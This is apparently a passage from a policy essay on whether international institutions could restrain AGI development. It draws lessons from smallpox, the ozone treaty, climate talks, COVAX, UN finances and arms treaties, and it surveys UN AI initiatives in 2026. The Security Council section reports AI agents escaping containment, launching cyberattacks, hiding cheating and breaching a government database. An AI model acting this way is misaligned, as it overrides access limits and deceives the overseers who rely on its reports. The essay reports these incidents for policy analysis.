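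Eradicating smallpox did not require either superpower to give up anything it valued, though. They behaved differently when restraint was called for. Both kept stocks of the virus, which the United States and Russia still hold, and WHO's members have repeatedly put off a decision to destroy them. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, the Soviet military was also secretly stockpiling smallpox as a weapon, even though the Soviet government had helped to eradicate the disease.

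### How the Montreal Protocol works

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and before anyone had firmly established its cause.

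The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their CFC production and use by about 1999. It later became much stricter because of its design.

- *Its members can tighten it quickly.* They can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members. The new schedule then binds everyone, without another round of ratification. In practice they have always agreed by consensus. They moved to a complete phase-out by 2000 and then brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.
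- *It limits trade with outsiders.* Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, sell CFCs to them or import products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. When few countries belonged, an outsider could still trade with the rest. As more joined, staying out became more expensive, and eventually every UN member state joined.
- *It pays for poorer countries to comply.* They had an extra ten years to stop using CFCs. Since 1991 richer members have also put more than $4 billion into a fund that covers the additional cost of switching. Seven richer and seven poorer countries run the fund together.

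Substitutes made phasing out CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It expected to sell the replacements at a higher price, which gave it a reason to support a treaty it might otherwise have fought.

The United States also had a reason to act whatever other countries did. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. By the same estimates, which Barrett reproduces in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the United States would still have gained $1,373 billion, 65 times what it spent, if it had made the same cuts alone.

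Members have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty has also survived serious cheating. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and global emissions soon fell back. Scientists could detect the cheating without entering China because the gas drifted to their instruments, but it still took them about six years.

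### Climate pledges without penalties

Climate negotiators copied parts of this design, with a framework treaty in 1992, regular scientific reports and lighter duties for poorer countries, but they never found an effective penalty. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrial countries binding targets, and a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But a country could avoid this penalty by leaving the treaty, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

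The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped binding targets. Each country chooses its own pledge, submits a new one every five years and reports on its progress. Missing a pledge has no legal consequence. Nearly every country joined on these terms, but the United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), estimated that the second withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in its warming projections.

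UNEP's next report, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises, put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024. It concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious limit. To bring warming back to that level by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Keeping all their pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

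| | Projected warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| On the world's course when countries signed the Paris Agreement | About 4°C |
| Under current policies | 2.8°C |
| If countries keep all their latest pledges | 2.6°C |

The first figure comes from the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the second from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) and the third from Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*.

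A fall of more than a degree is a real achievement, but it is hard to say how much of it the Paris Agreement caused. UNEP found evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It also found that solar and wind power had grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts (reprinted in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany subsidised demand for them and China built enormous factories. Both governments started before the 2015 agreement, partly to create jobs and increase exports.

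The talks also have no equivalent of Montreal's two-thirds vote. Countries never agreed on a voting rule in the 1990s, so they decide by consensus. In November 2026 the annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main political text. A small group of countries had blocked any wording on fossil fuels, and a larger group refused a text that left them out, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blamed the European Union for threatening to walk out. They write for a campaign network that sides with developing countries, and the European Parliament isn't neutral either. In both accounts, any determined group can stop the process. Countries also failed to agree at Antalya on how the talks should make decisions, and postponed the question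 to the next conference.

### Sharing vaccines in a pandemic

In 2020 WHO and two vaccine organisations set up COVAX to buy Covid vaccines for the whole world. Governments would pool their orders, and COVAX would distribute doses in proportion to population until every participating country had enough for 20 per cent of its people. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries.

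COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. Rich governments had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money, so their orders came first. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India halted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021 as its own hospitals filled up. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses. The doses saved many lives, but would have saved more if they had arrived on time.

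Governments had praised fair sharing of vaccines and then supplied their own citizens first, as voters expected. A joint AGI project meant to share its benefits would depend on a similar promise. That promise might be easier to keep in one respect, because software, unlike vaccine doses, can be shared without leaving less for its owner. But the computing power needed to run the most capable models is limited, and governments might hoard it in an emergency as they hoarded vaccines.

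The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, was meant to improve on the UN's earlier handling of disease. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it explicitly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part in the final negotiations.

Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned exchange, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside for WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and medicines they produced in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Poorer countries fear that they will hand over the virus and again wait for the vaccine, while richer ones fear that conditions will slow research.

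WHO's members missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes two competing designs, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include legally binding contracts with users of the shared material, but the two sides disagree about where to keep the data, when a company would start to owe anything, and whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported that nearly every regional group that spoke when talks resumed in September brought up contracts.

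James Love, who runs a group that campaigns for access to medicines, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that the threat of withholding a virus is weak because a company can often get the same virus elsewhere. He says governments have far more power when a company asks permission to sell a vaccine, and could make sharing a condition of that permission. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a rule works best at a point the developer cannot avoid, such as the purchase of chips.

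In November 2026 WHO members repeated that they would finish the PABS annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they do, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after Covid appeared, and it will take effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

### Do global goals speed anything up?

In 2000 the UN's members made promises that became the eight Millennium Development Goals. These included halving the rate of extreme poverty and cutting child deaths by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015. The goals were not binding and came with no money. They were meant to work by giving donors and governments a short list of numerical targets, a deadline and published data that would embarrass those who fell behind.

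The world halved the extreme poverty rate by 2010, five years before the deadline set in the UN's Millennium Development Goals. But China accounted for most of the fall, and its rapid growth had begun two decades before the goals existed.

A better test is whether progress sped up after the goals were set. *Change of Pace* (2018), by John McArthur and Krista Rasmussen, applies this test by projecting earlier trends forward and comparing them with what happened. Suppose child mortality in a country was falling by 2 per cent a year before the goals and by 4 per cent a year afterwards. Over 15 years, a rate of 100 deaths per thousand births would fall to 74 on the old trend and to 54 on the new one. The difference of 20 deaths per thousand measures the acceleration. The paper adds up such differences across countries and causes of death, and estimates that at least 21 million more people were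 alive in 2015 than if earlier trends had continued, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. The gains on hunger and clean water were much less clear.

Howard Friedman had reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals* (2013). He found no general acceleration after 2000, and many of the improvements that did speed up had begun to before then. His data ended several years sooner, which may explain part of the disagreement.

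Neither study can show how much the goals achieved, because they applied to every country at once and researchers have no comparison group. Large new funds for vaccines, malaria and HIV also became available after 2000, including an American HIV programme that President Bush launched in 2003. The goals may have helped to raise this money. But progress sped up most where donors could pay for something that already worked, such as a vaccine, a bed net or HIV drugs, much as they had with smallpox.

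The Sustainable Development Goals, which replaced the first set in 2015, are far less focused, with 17 goals and 169 targets for 2030. *Scientific Evidence on the Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), a review of more than 3,000 studies by Frank Biermann and colleagues, found that the goals had changed how governments talked much more than what they did. In 2025 the UN reported that 35 per cent of the targets it could assess were on track or making moderate progress, while 18 per cent had gone backwards since 2015. In October 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres said the goals were "slipping further from reach", according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

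### What the UN has to spend

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than the year before. It pays for the headquarters, diplomacy and human rights work, but not for peacekeeping or for agencies such as WHO. Many members pay late or not at all. In October they owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping (Bhardwaj, 2026, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*). The United States paid $827 million in September but still owed about $4.2 billion (Navarro, 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*), roughly three-quarters of the total owed.

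An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. When dues arrived late, the UN delayed its programmes and ended the year with part of its budget unspent. It then had to credit that amount to all its members, including those that had never paid. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change meant the regular budget would not have to give up $420 million in January 2027. He said the budget would still run out of cash after August unless members paid.

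The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026. Under UN80, a reform programme Guterres launched in 2025, it is also merging administrative work and moving jobs from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Nairobi. He proposed cutting the 2027 budget by a further 1.2 per cent and warned that efficiency could not make up for unpaid dues. WHO, which lost its largest contributor when the United States left in January 2026, reduced its two-year budget by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion.

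AI companies spend on a larger scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $91 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres. The UN's annual regular budget would cover about two weeks of that investment. The entire UN system, including food aid and all the agencies, spent just under $70 billion in 2023.

An AI agency would not have to match this, since nuclear inspectors have a budget of a little over €400 million a year. It would need to hire people whom AI companies pay many times a UN salary, and it would need income that a great power could not cut off. An annual charge on registered chips might provide that income. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips, so charging $20 per chip would raise $400 million a year. The United States could not cut off this income just by failing to pay dues, but it could still refuse to let the agency collect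 the charge from American companies.

### Why some of these efforts worked

Barrett's classes, which sort problems by whose effort decides the result, explain part of this record.

| Case | Kind of problem | Cost of taking part | What happened to a country that held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Weakest link | Low, with help from donors | Others offered vaccine, money and staff |
| Ozone | Aggregate effort | Modest, because of substitutes | It lost trade with members |
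| Climate | Aggregate effort | High | No penalty under the Paris Agreement |
| Covid vaccines | Single best effort to invent them, but not to share them | High while doses were scarce | No penalty |
| Poverty | Mostly national, with outside aid | High | No penalty |

The last two cases fit the scheme badly. Knowledge of how to make a vaccine can benefit every country, but doses and schools benefit only the people who receive them. The smallpox case fits well, and it shows that solving a weakest link problem requires helping the countries that are struggling.

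Ozone and climate are the same kind of problem but turned out very differently, so the kind of problem does not determine the result. The cost of complying and the penalty for refusing mattered more. None of the five cases was purely a problem of mutual restraint, as a limit on AGI would be. Ozone comes closest, since success depended on countries giving something up.

### Is ozone the best model for AI?

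The Montreal Protocol has restrained an industry worldwide more successfully than any other treaty, which makes it a natural model for AI. It began with modest limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, before the science was complete, and became stricter as the evidence improved. A cap on training compute would also have to fall repeatedly as training methods improved, and legislatures could not ratify a new treaty each time. Members of an AI treaty could adopt Montreal's rule that a vote changes the limits for everyone, although the United States and China would each insist on a veto.

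An AI treaty could also copy the trade rules, with members refusing to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside it. This would hurt those countries more as more suppliers joined, but like the trade bans in Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, it would be weakest against the United States and China.

Countries have less reason to slow AGI development than they had to cut CFCs. The United States expected to get 38 per cent of the ozone treaty's benefits even if no other country cut its CFCs. If it stopped AI development alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Giving up CFCs also brought no military disadvantage, and companies had substitutes to sell, but AGI has no substitute that would satisfy a government trying to outdo its rivals.

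Cheating on an AI treaty could also be harder to detect and more dangerous than cheating on the ozone treaty. Producers in China released CFC-11 illegally for years, but the damage was small enough for the ozone layer to keep recovering. Hidden AI training leaves nothing in the atmosphere for other countries to measure, and a single successful run might cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent. Ozone diplomacy was also slow by the standards of AI. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and another nine before rich countries stopped producing CFCs.

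The Montreal Protocol is therefore a useful model for drafting an AI treaty, but it is poor evidence of whether governments would accept one. Their motives would be closer to those of 1987 if they came to think that much of the danger came from their own laboratories. Restraining those laboratories would then protect a government's own people whatever its rival did, just as the United States could have protected its people by giving up CFCs alone.

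## What the UN has done about AI, and whether it can act in time

The UN has worked on AI in earnest since 2023. It has created a scientific panel and an annual conference, discussed AI in the Security Council at least four times and called for a common safety framework. None of this obliges any government or company to slow AI development or report accidents.

### From an advisory body to an annual conference

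Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, China Daily (2023) reported. Later that year he appointed an advisory body to work out what the UN should do. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue for the time being, and governments accepted both. It did not recommend an agency, but said governments might need one with powers to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

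| Step | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body (2023–24) | Experts chosen by Guterres proposed new institutions | Advice only |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | All 193 member states promised to cooperate on AI and to create the panel and the dialogue | A political promise with no penalty |
| Scientific panel (created August 2025) | Forty experts assess the evidence every year | Advice only |
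| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (created August 2025) | Governments, companies and campaigners meet once a year, in Geneva or New York | Talks only |
| Security Council briefing (23 September 2026) | Four outside speakers gave evidence and governments responded | The Council can bind every member state, but a briefing decides nothing |
| Bridgetown summit (23 November 2026) | Guterres called for a framework for managing AI risks | None |

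The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI, so a training run in a defence ministry's data centre is outside their remit.

The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker. The panel presented a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, an AI fund, a training network and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental costs. These may all be worthwhile, but none would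 affect how fast anyone builds a more capable model.

The UN took nearly three years to get from the advisory body to that first report. The panel has worked faster since. In September it published a brief on AI agents that covered the July attack on Hugging Face. In the brief, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

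Giving the panel or the Dialogue more power will take longer. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate both for Kenya, told Stokel-Walker that the latest alarm about AI was unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. The next chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028.

Some binding international law already applies to AI. Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists to make biological weapons, including attempts that use a chatbot, but it doesn't limit how capable chatbots may be. The Council of Europe, not the UN, produced the first treaty specifically on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national defence and sets no limit on AI development.

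### What countries and companies asked for

UN officials give different figures for how many leaders raised AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. When he closed the general debate on 28 September, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 of the 194 speakers had done so (UN News, *The Takeaway Day 6*, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, put the number at 135, compared with three in 2017 (UN News, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

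Rahman counted speeches in the debate, while Gill referred to the whole high-level week, which includes other meetings. That probably explains the gap, though neither published a method. Rahman's count is safer to use because the total number of speakers is known. By that count, about two-thirds of them mentioned AI, more than discussed climate change or human rights. But the count measures attention to AI rather than agreement about it, and presumably includes Trump's attack on international oversight.

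The Security Council met on AI that same week because France held its presidency. The year before, members had disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. France argued that it was, because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, as the Center on International Cooperation explains.

The French foreign minister told the meeting that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He wanted countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain's foreign secretary asked for safe models, more openness from companies and better preparation for accidents, and said that AI would bring its full benefits only once regulation was in place. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for equal attention to development and security.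 These summaries come from Shang and Tan, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds that Fu attacked "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to accept public oversight.

Of the three countries, France comes closest to supporting management of the pace of development. The United States rejected global governance. China supports it, but much of what China asked for was wider access to AI, which a country can want while still opposing any limit on its own laboratories.

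Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before building collective defences, and warned against regulating too much as well as too little.

The four invited speakers were more specific. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He called for frontier AI to be licensed and rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them, saying "The race is not a law of nature." *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his testimony. According to Xinhua, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for governments and engineers to warn one another of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for ways to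 verify commitments and for shared tests of whether a model might escape control. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked by the agents, suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do.

Licensing would have let governments refuse a new model, while the other requests would mostly give them better information. That information could make it easier to agree on a limit later, but would not create one.

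Even Aguirre wants each country, rather than the UN, to enforce demands that include a halt to recursive self-improvement and criminal liability for executives. Smaller coalitions have also been gathering support. Finland and Norway led a declaration that AI must stay under human control, which began with 22 countries in September. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call for control of frontier models.

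### A framework that is not a treaty

Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, hosted the summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres called on governments to begin discussing an "AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year.

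Gill had said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty, it's not regulation", but something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated text and left out military uses. Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", a good summary of managing the pace. But this kind of framework would not give anyone the power to stop a company that went faster.

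Smaller states often asked for protection and access. Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale. Such a switch could end a model's use in Barbados, but it would not slow the training of the next one in California or stop an agent abroad from attacking.

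Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. Poorer countries do need help. Gill said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Governments that feel left behind want AI to reach them sooner, so support for UN action on AI doesn't imply support for slowing AI down.

President Macron of France proposed stronger pressure. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets, and said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Europe's market is large enough for such a condition to matter if the principles became law and required companies to wait.

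Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Guterres set a similar one in 2023, when he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the best test so far of how quickly governments can agree on rules for AI. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. They set up a formal group of experts in 2016. In November 2026, 13 years after the first decision, they agreed to start developing rules.

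They gave themselves two years to do it and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse". Deen (2026) is more pessimistic in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, pointing to the growing use of such weapons, particularly drones, in wars from Ukraine to Iran.

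The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. But most of the delay arose because several of the countries that make these weapons did not want binding rules, and a faster timetable would not have changed their minds. A limit on AGI would face the same difficulty.

Governments can get around a veto by negotiating elsewhere. Talks on landmines under the same convention produced only weak restrictions in May 1996. That October, Canada invited willing countries to sign a complete ban by the end of the following year, and 122 did. The ban took effect in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. The ban has still saved many lives, because each country that gives up landmines reduces the harm. A limit on AGI that left out the United States and China would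 achieve far less.

### How long treaties take

| Treaty | First formal proposal, or promise to negotiate | Took effect | Time taken | Position of the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | October 1996 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months | United States, Russia and China outside |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | October 1963 | 9 years 6 months | United States and Soviet Union joined; China and France did not |
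| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | United States and Soviet Union joined; China and France waited until 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1972 | April 1997 | 25 years | All five permanent members of the Security Council joined |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | April 1954 | Not in force | More than 72 years so far | United States and China have not ratified it |

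The starting dates are debatable. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, but governments didn't draft the comprehensive ban until 1994 to 1996. Thirty years later, it still lacks the ratifications it needs. The drafting was quick compared with the time the great powers spent deciding whether they wanted a ban and, later, whether to ratify it.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

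METR reported in November 2026 that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If time horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year and about 1,000-fold in three years.

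Britain's AI minister gave a slower estimate in a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan said government tests had found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend.

| If agreement takes | Growth at one doubling every 3.6 months | Growth at one doubling every 5 months |
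|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 year, Guterres's target for a framework | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| 2 years, the time allowed for rules on autonomous weapons | 100-fold | 28-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 150-fold |

METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the faster trend held, they would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven working weeks, and about 27,000 hours in three years, or 13 years of full-time work. An agreement that moved as fast as the landmine ban would take effect after task length had grown more than 250-fold. Over the time that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, task length would grow by a factor in the hundreds of billions. That figure shows how little the drafters of such a treaty could know about the technology they were regulating, though it is not a forecast.

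METR's figures come largely from software tasks, and a model that fails half the time on a long task may be of little use without supervision. The trend could also slow. Task length does not measure danger, so a thousandfold increase in it does not make a model a thousand times more dangerous.

The comparison is a strong argument against negotiating a detailed treaty from scratch, with thresholds that only a new round of ratification could change. It is a weaker argument against a short treaty whose members can adjust the limits by vote, as they can under the ozone treaty. If a halt took effect and people kept to it, capabilities would mostly stop growing, apart from gains that people could still get from existing models. The harm from delay therefore comes from whatever developers build before the limit begins.

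### What governments have done after a shock

Defenders of treaties reply that governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The best example is their response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, which Soviet officials were slow to admit. By September, IAEA members had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It took effect in October, six months after the explosion.

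The Security Council has acted faster still. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks, it ordered every country to make financing terrorism a crime and freeze terrorists' money.

Fear has also led great powers to restrict themselves. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, the two countries and Britain finished negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and took effect that October.

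These agreements were reached quickly largely because they asked governments to give up little. Reporting an accident is a small burden. The order on terrorist money bound every country, but it did not require any great power to give up a weapon. The test ban went further, but the two sides had quarrelled for years over how many inspections they needed to detect underground tests. They reached agreement by leaving those tests out, and both then carried out more tests than they had before the treaty.

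It also helped that the drafters of the convention could work from voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1985. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations took far longer, coming into force in October 1996, ten years after Chernobyl. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties.

The leading powers can also pause without a treaty. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, only two days after announcing that it would. Parallel pauses in Washington and Beijing would be the quickest way to restrain AI development and could give negotiators the time they need, but they would be just as quick to end.

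The AI incidents of 2026 have been a mild shock. The Security Council met about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Washington and Beijing announced a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for better incident reporting, and Guterres repeated the call in Bridgetown. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told Stokel-Walker that reporting was where international action might be achievable.

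A binding duty to report serious AI incidents is therefore a fair test of whether the UN can act in time. If governments moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl, one would take effect in January 2027, six months after the attack on Hugging Face. They have not agreed on one, even though they would give up far less by accepting it than by accepting a limit on training.

A worse disaster might make them willing to accept such a limit, but they would then need thresholds, inspectors and a draft treaty almost at once. The UN has no such draft under negotiation.

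## Who would hold the power, and what would stop its abuse

Governments that wrote a treaty hastily after a disaster would probably focus more on stopping AGI than on restraining the body they created to stop it. But a body with enough power to enforce a limit by closing any laboratory in the world could also use that power to close its critics' laboratories and leave its allies' open.

### A world with no rival and no refuge

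Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against world government in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted states to accept common rules, but he preferred a federation of free states to a single power ruling them all. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, followed him in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars as regions fought for their freedom.

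Scholars disagree about what kind of world state Kant feared. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), took him to be warning against one created by force, a reading that leaves room for one that countries joined freely. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replied that any world state would be dangerous, however it began, because it would lack two things that restrain ordinary governments.

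- *Foreign competition.* A ruler with rivals needs wealth to stay strong. Kant thought that wealth requires free enterprise, so rivalry gives even a despot a reason to leave people some freedom.
- *An attentive public.* Citizens resist abuses by following and debating what their government does. Decisions made for the whole world are remote from their lives, and Fang cited research showing that political participation falls as communities grow.

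AGI could remove the first restraint even without a world state. A government whose machines produced most of its wealth would depend less on free and educated citizens.

In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument from twentieth-century history. He observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concluded that such a regime can last only if it controls who succeeds the leader. But to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn from them, and some come to doubt the system. A totalitarian world government would have no free rival to defeat it or make its future leaders doubt the system, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

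Writing on Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He warned that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours considered the risk of truly perpetual totalitarianism much lower. The group thought some increase in global cooperation was probably worth the danger, though it was unsure how to weigh the two.

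The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, points out that a small risk adds up over time. A world government with a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming totalitarian each year would have about a 10 per cent chance of doing so over a century and a 63 per cent chance over a thousand years. But the risk of nuclear war or an AI disaster adds up in the same way. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that global institutions able to settle disputes and reduce rivalry between great powers would make human extinction less likely.

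Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's 2005 post, objected that a world ruler would lack the foreign enemy that despots use to justify emergency powers. This is a fair point about world government in general, but it applies less to a body created to stop AGI, which could always claim that someone was secretly training a dangerous model. Outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

### Three replies to the fear of tyranny

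Some philosophers reply that a global authority does not need the final say on everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Pogge's plan, in which a global body would decide some questions and states would decide others. Deudney's system of mutual restraint would have no ruler at the top. Such limits would leave countries able to resist a tyrant, but a country could also use its army to resist a legitimate order, for example by defending an illegal data centre.

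Others would limit the body's purpose. The IAEA sends inspectors to most countries, yet few people fear that it will rule them, because it has no police, courts or taxes. Caplan's argument applies fully only to a body that controls armed force everywhere. An AI agency could start almost as small as the IAEA, though it would have to monitor more as AI training became cheaper.

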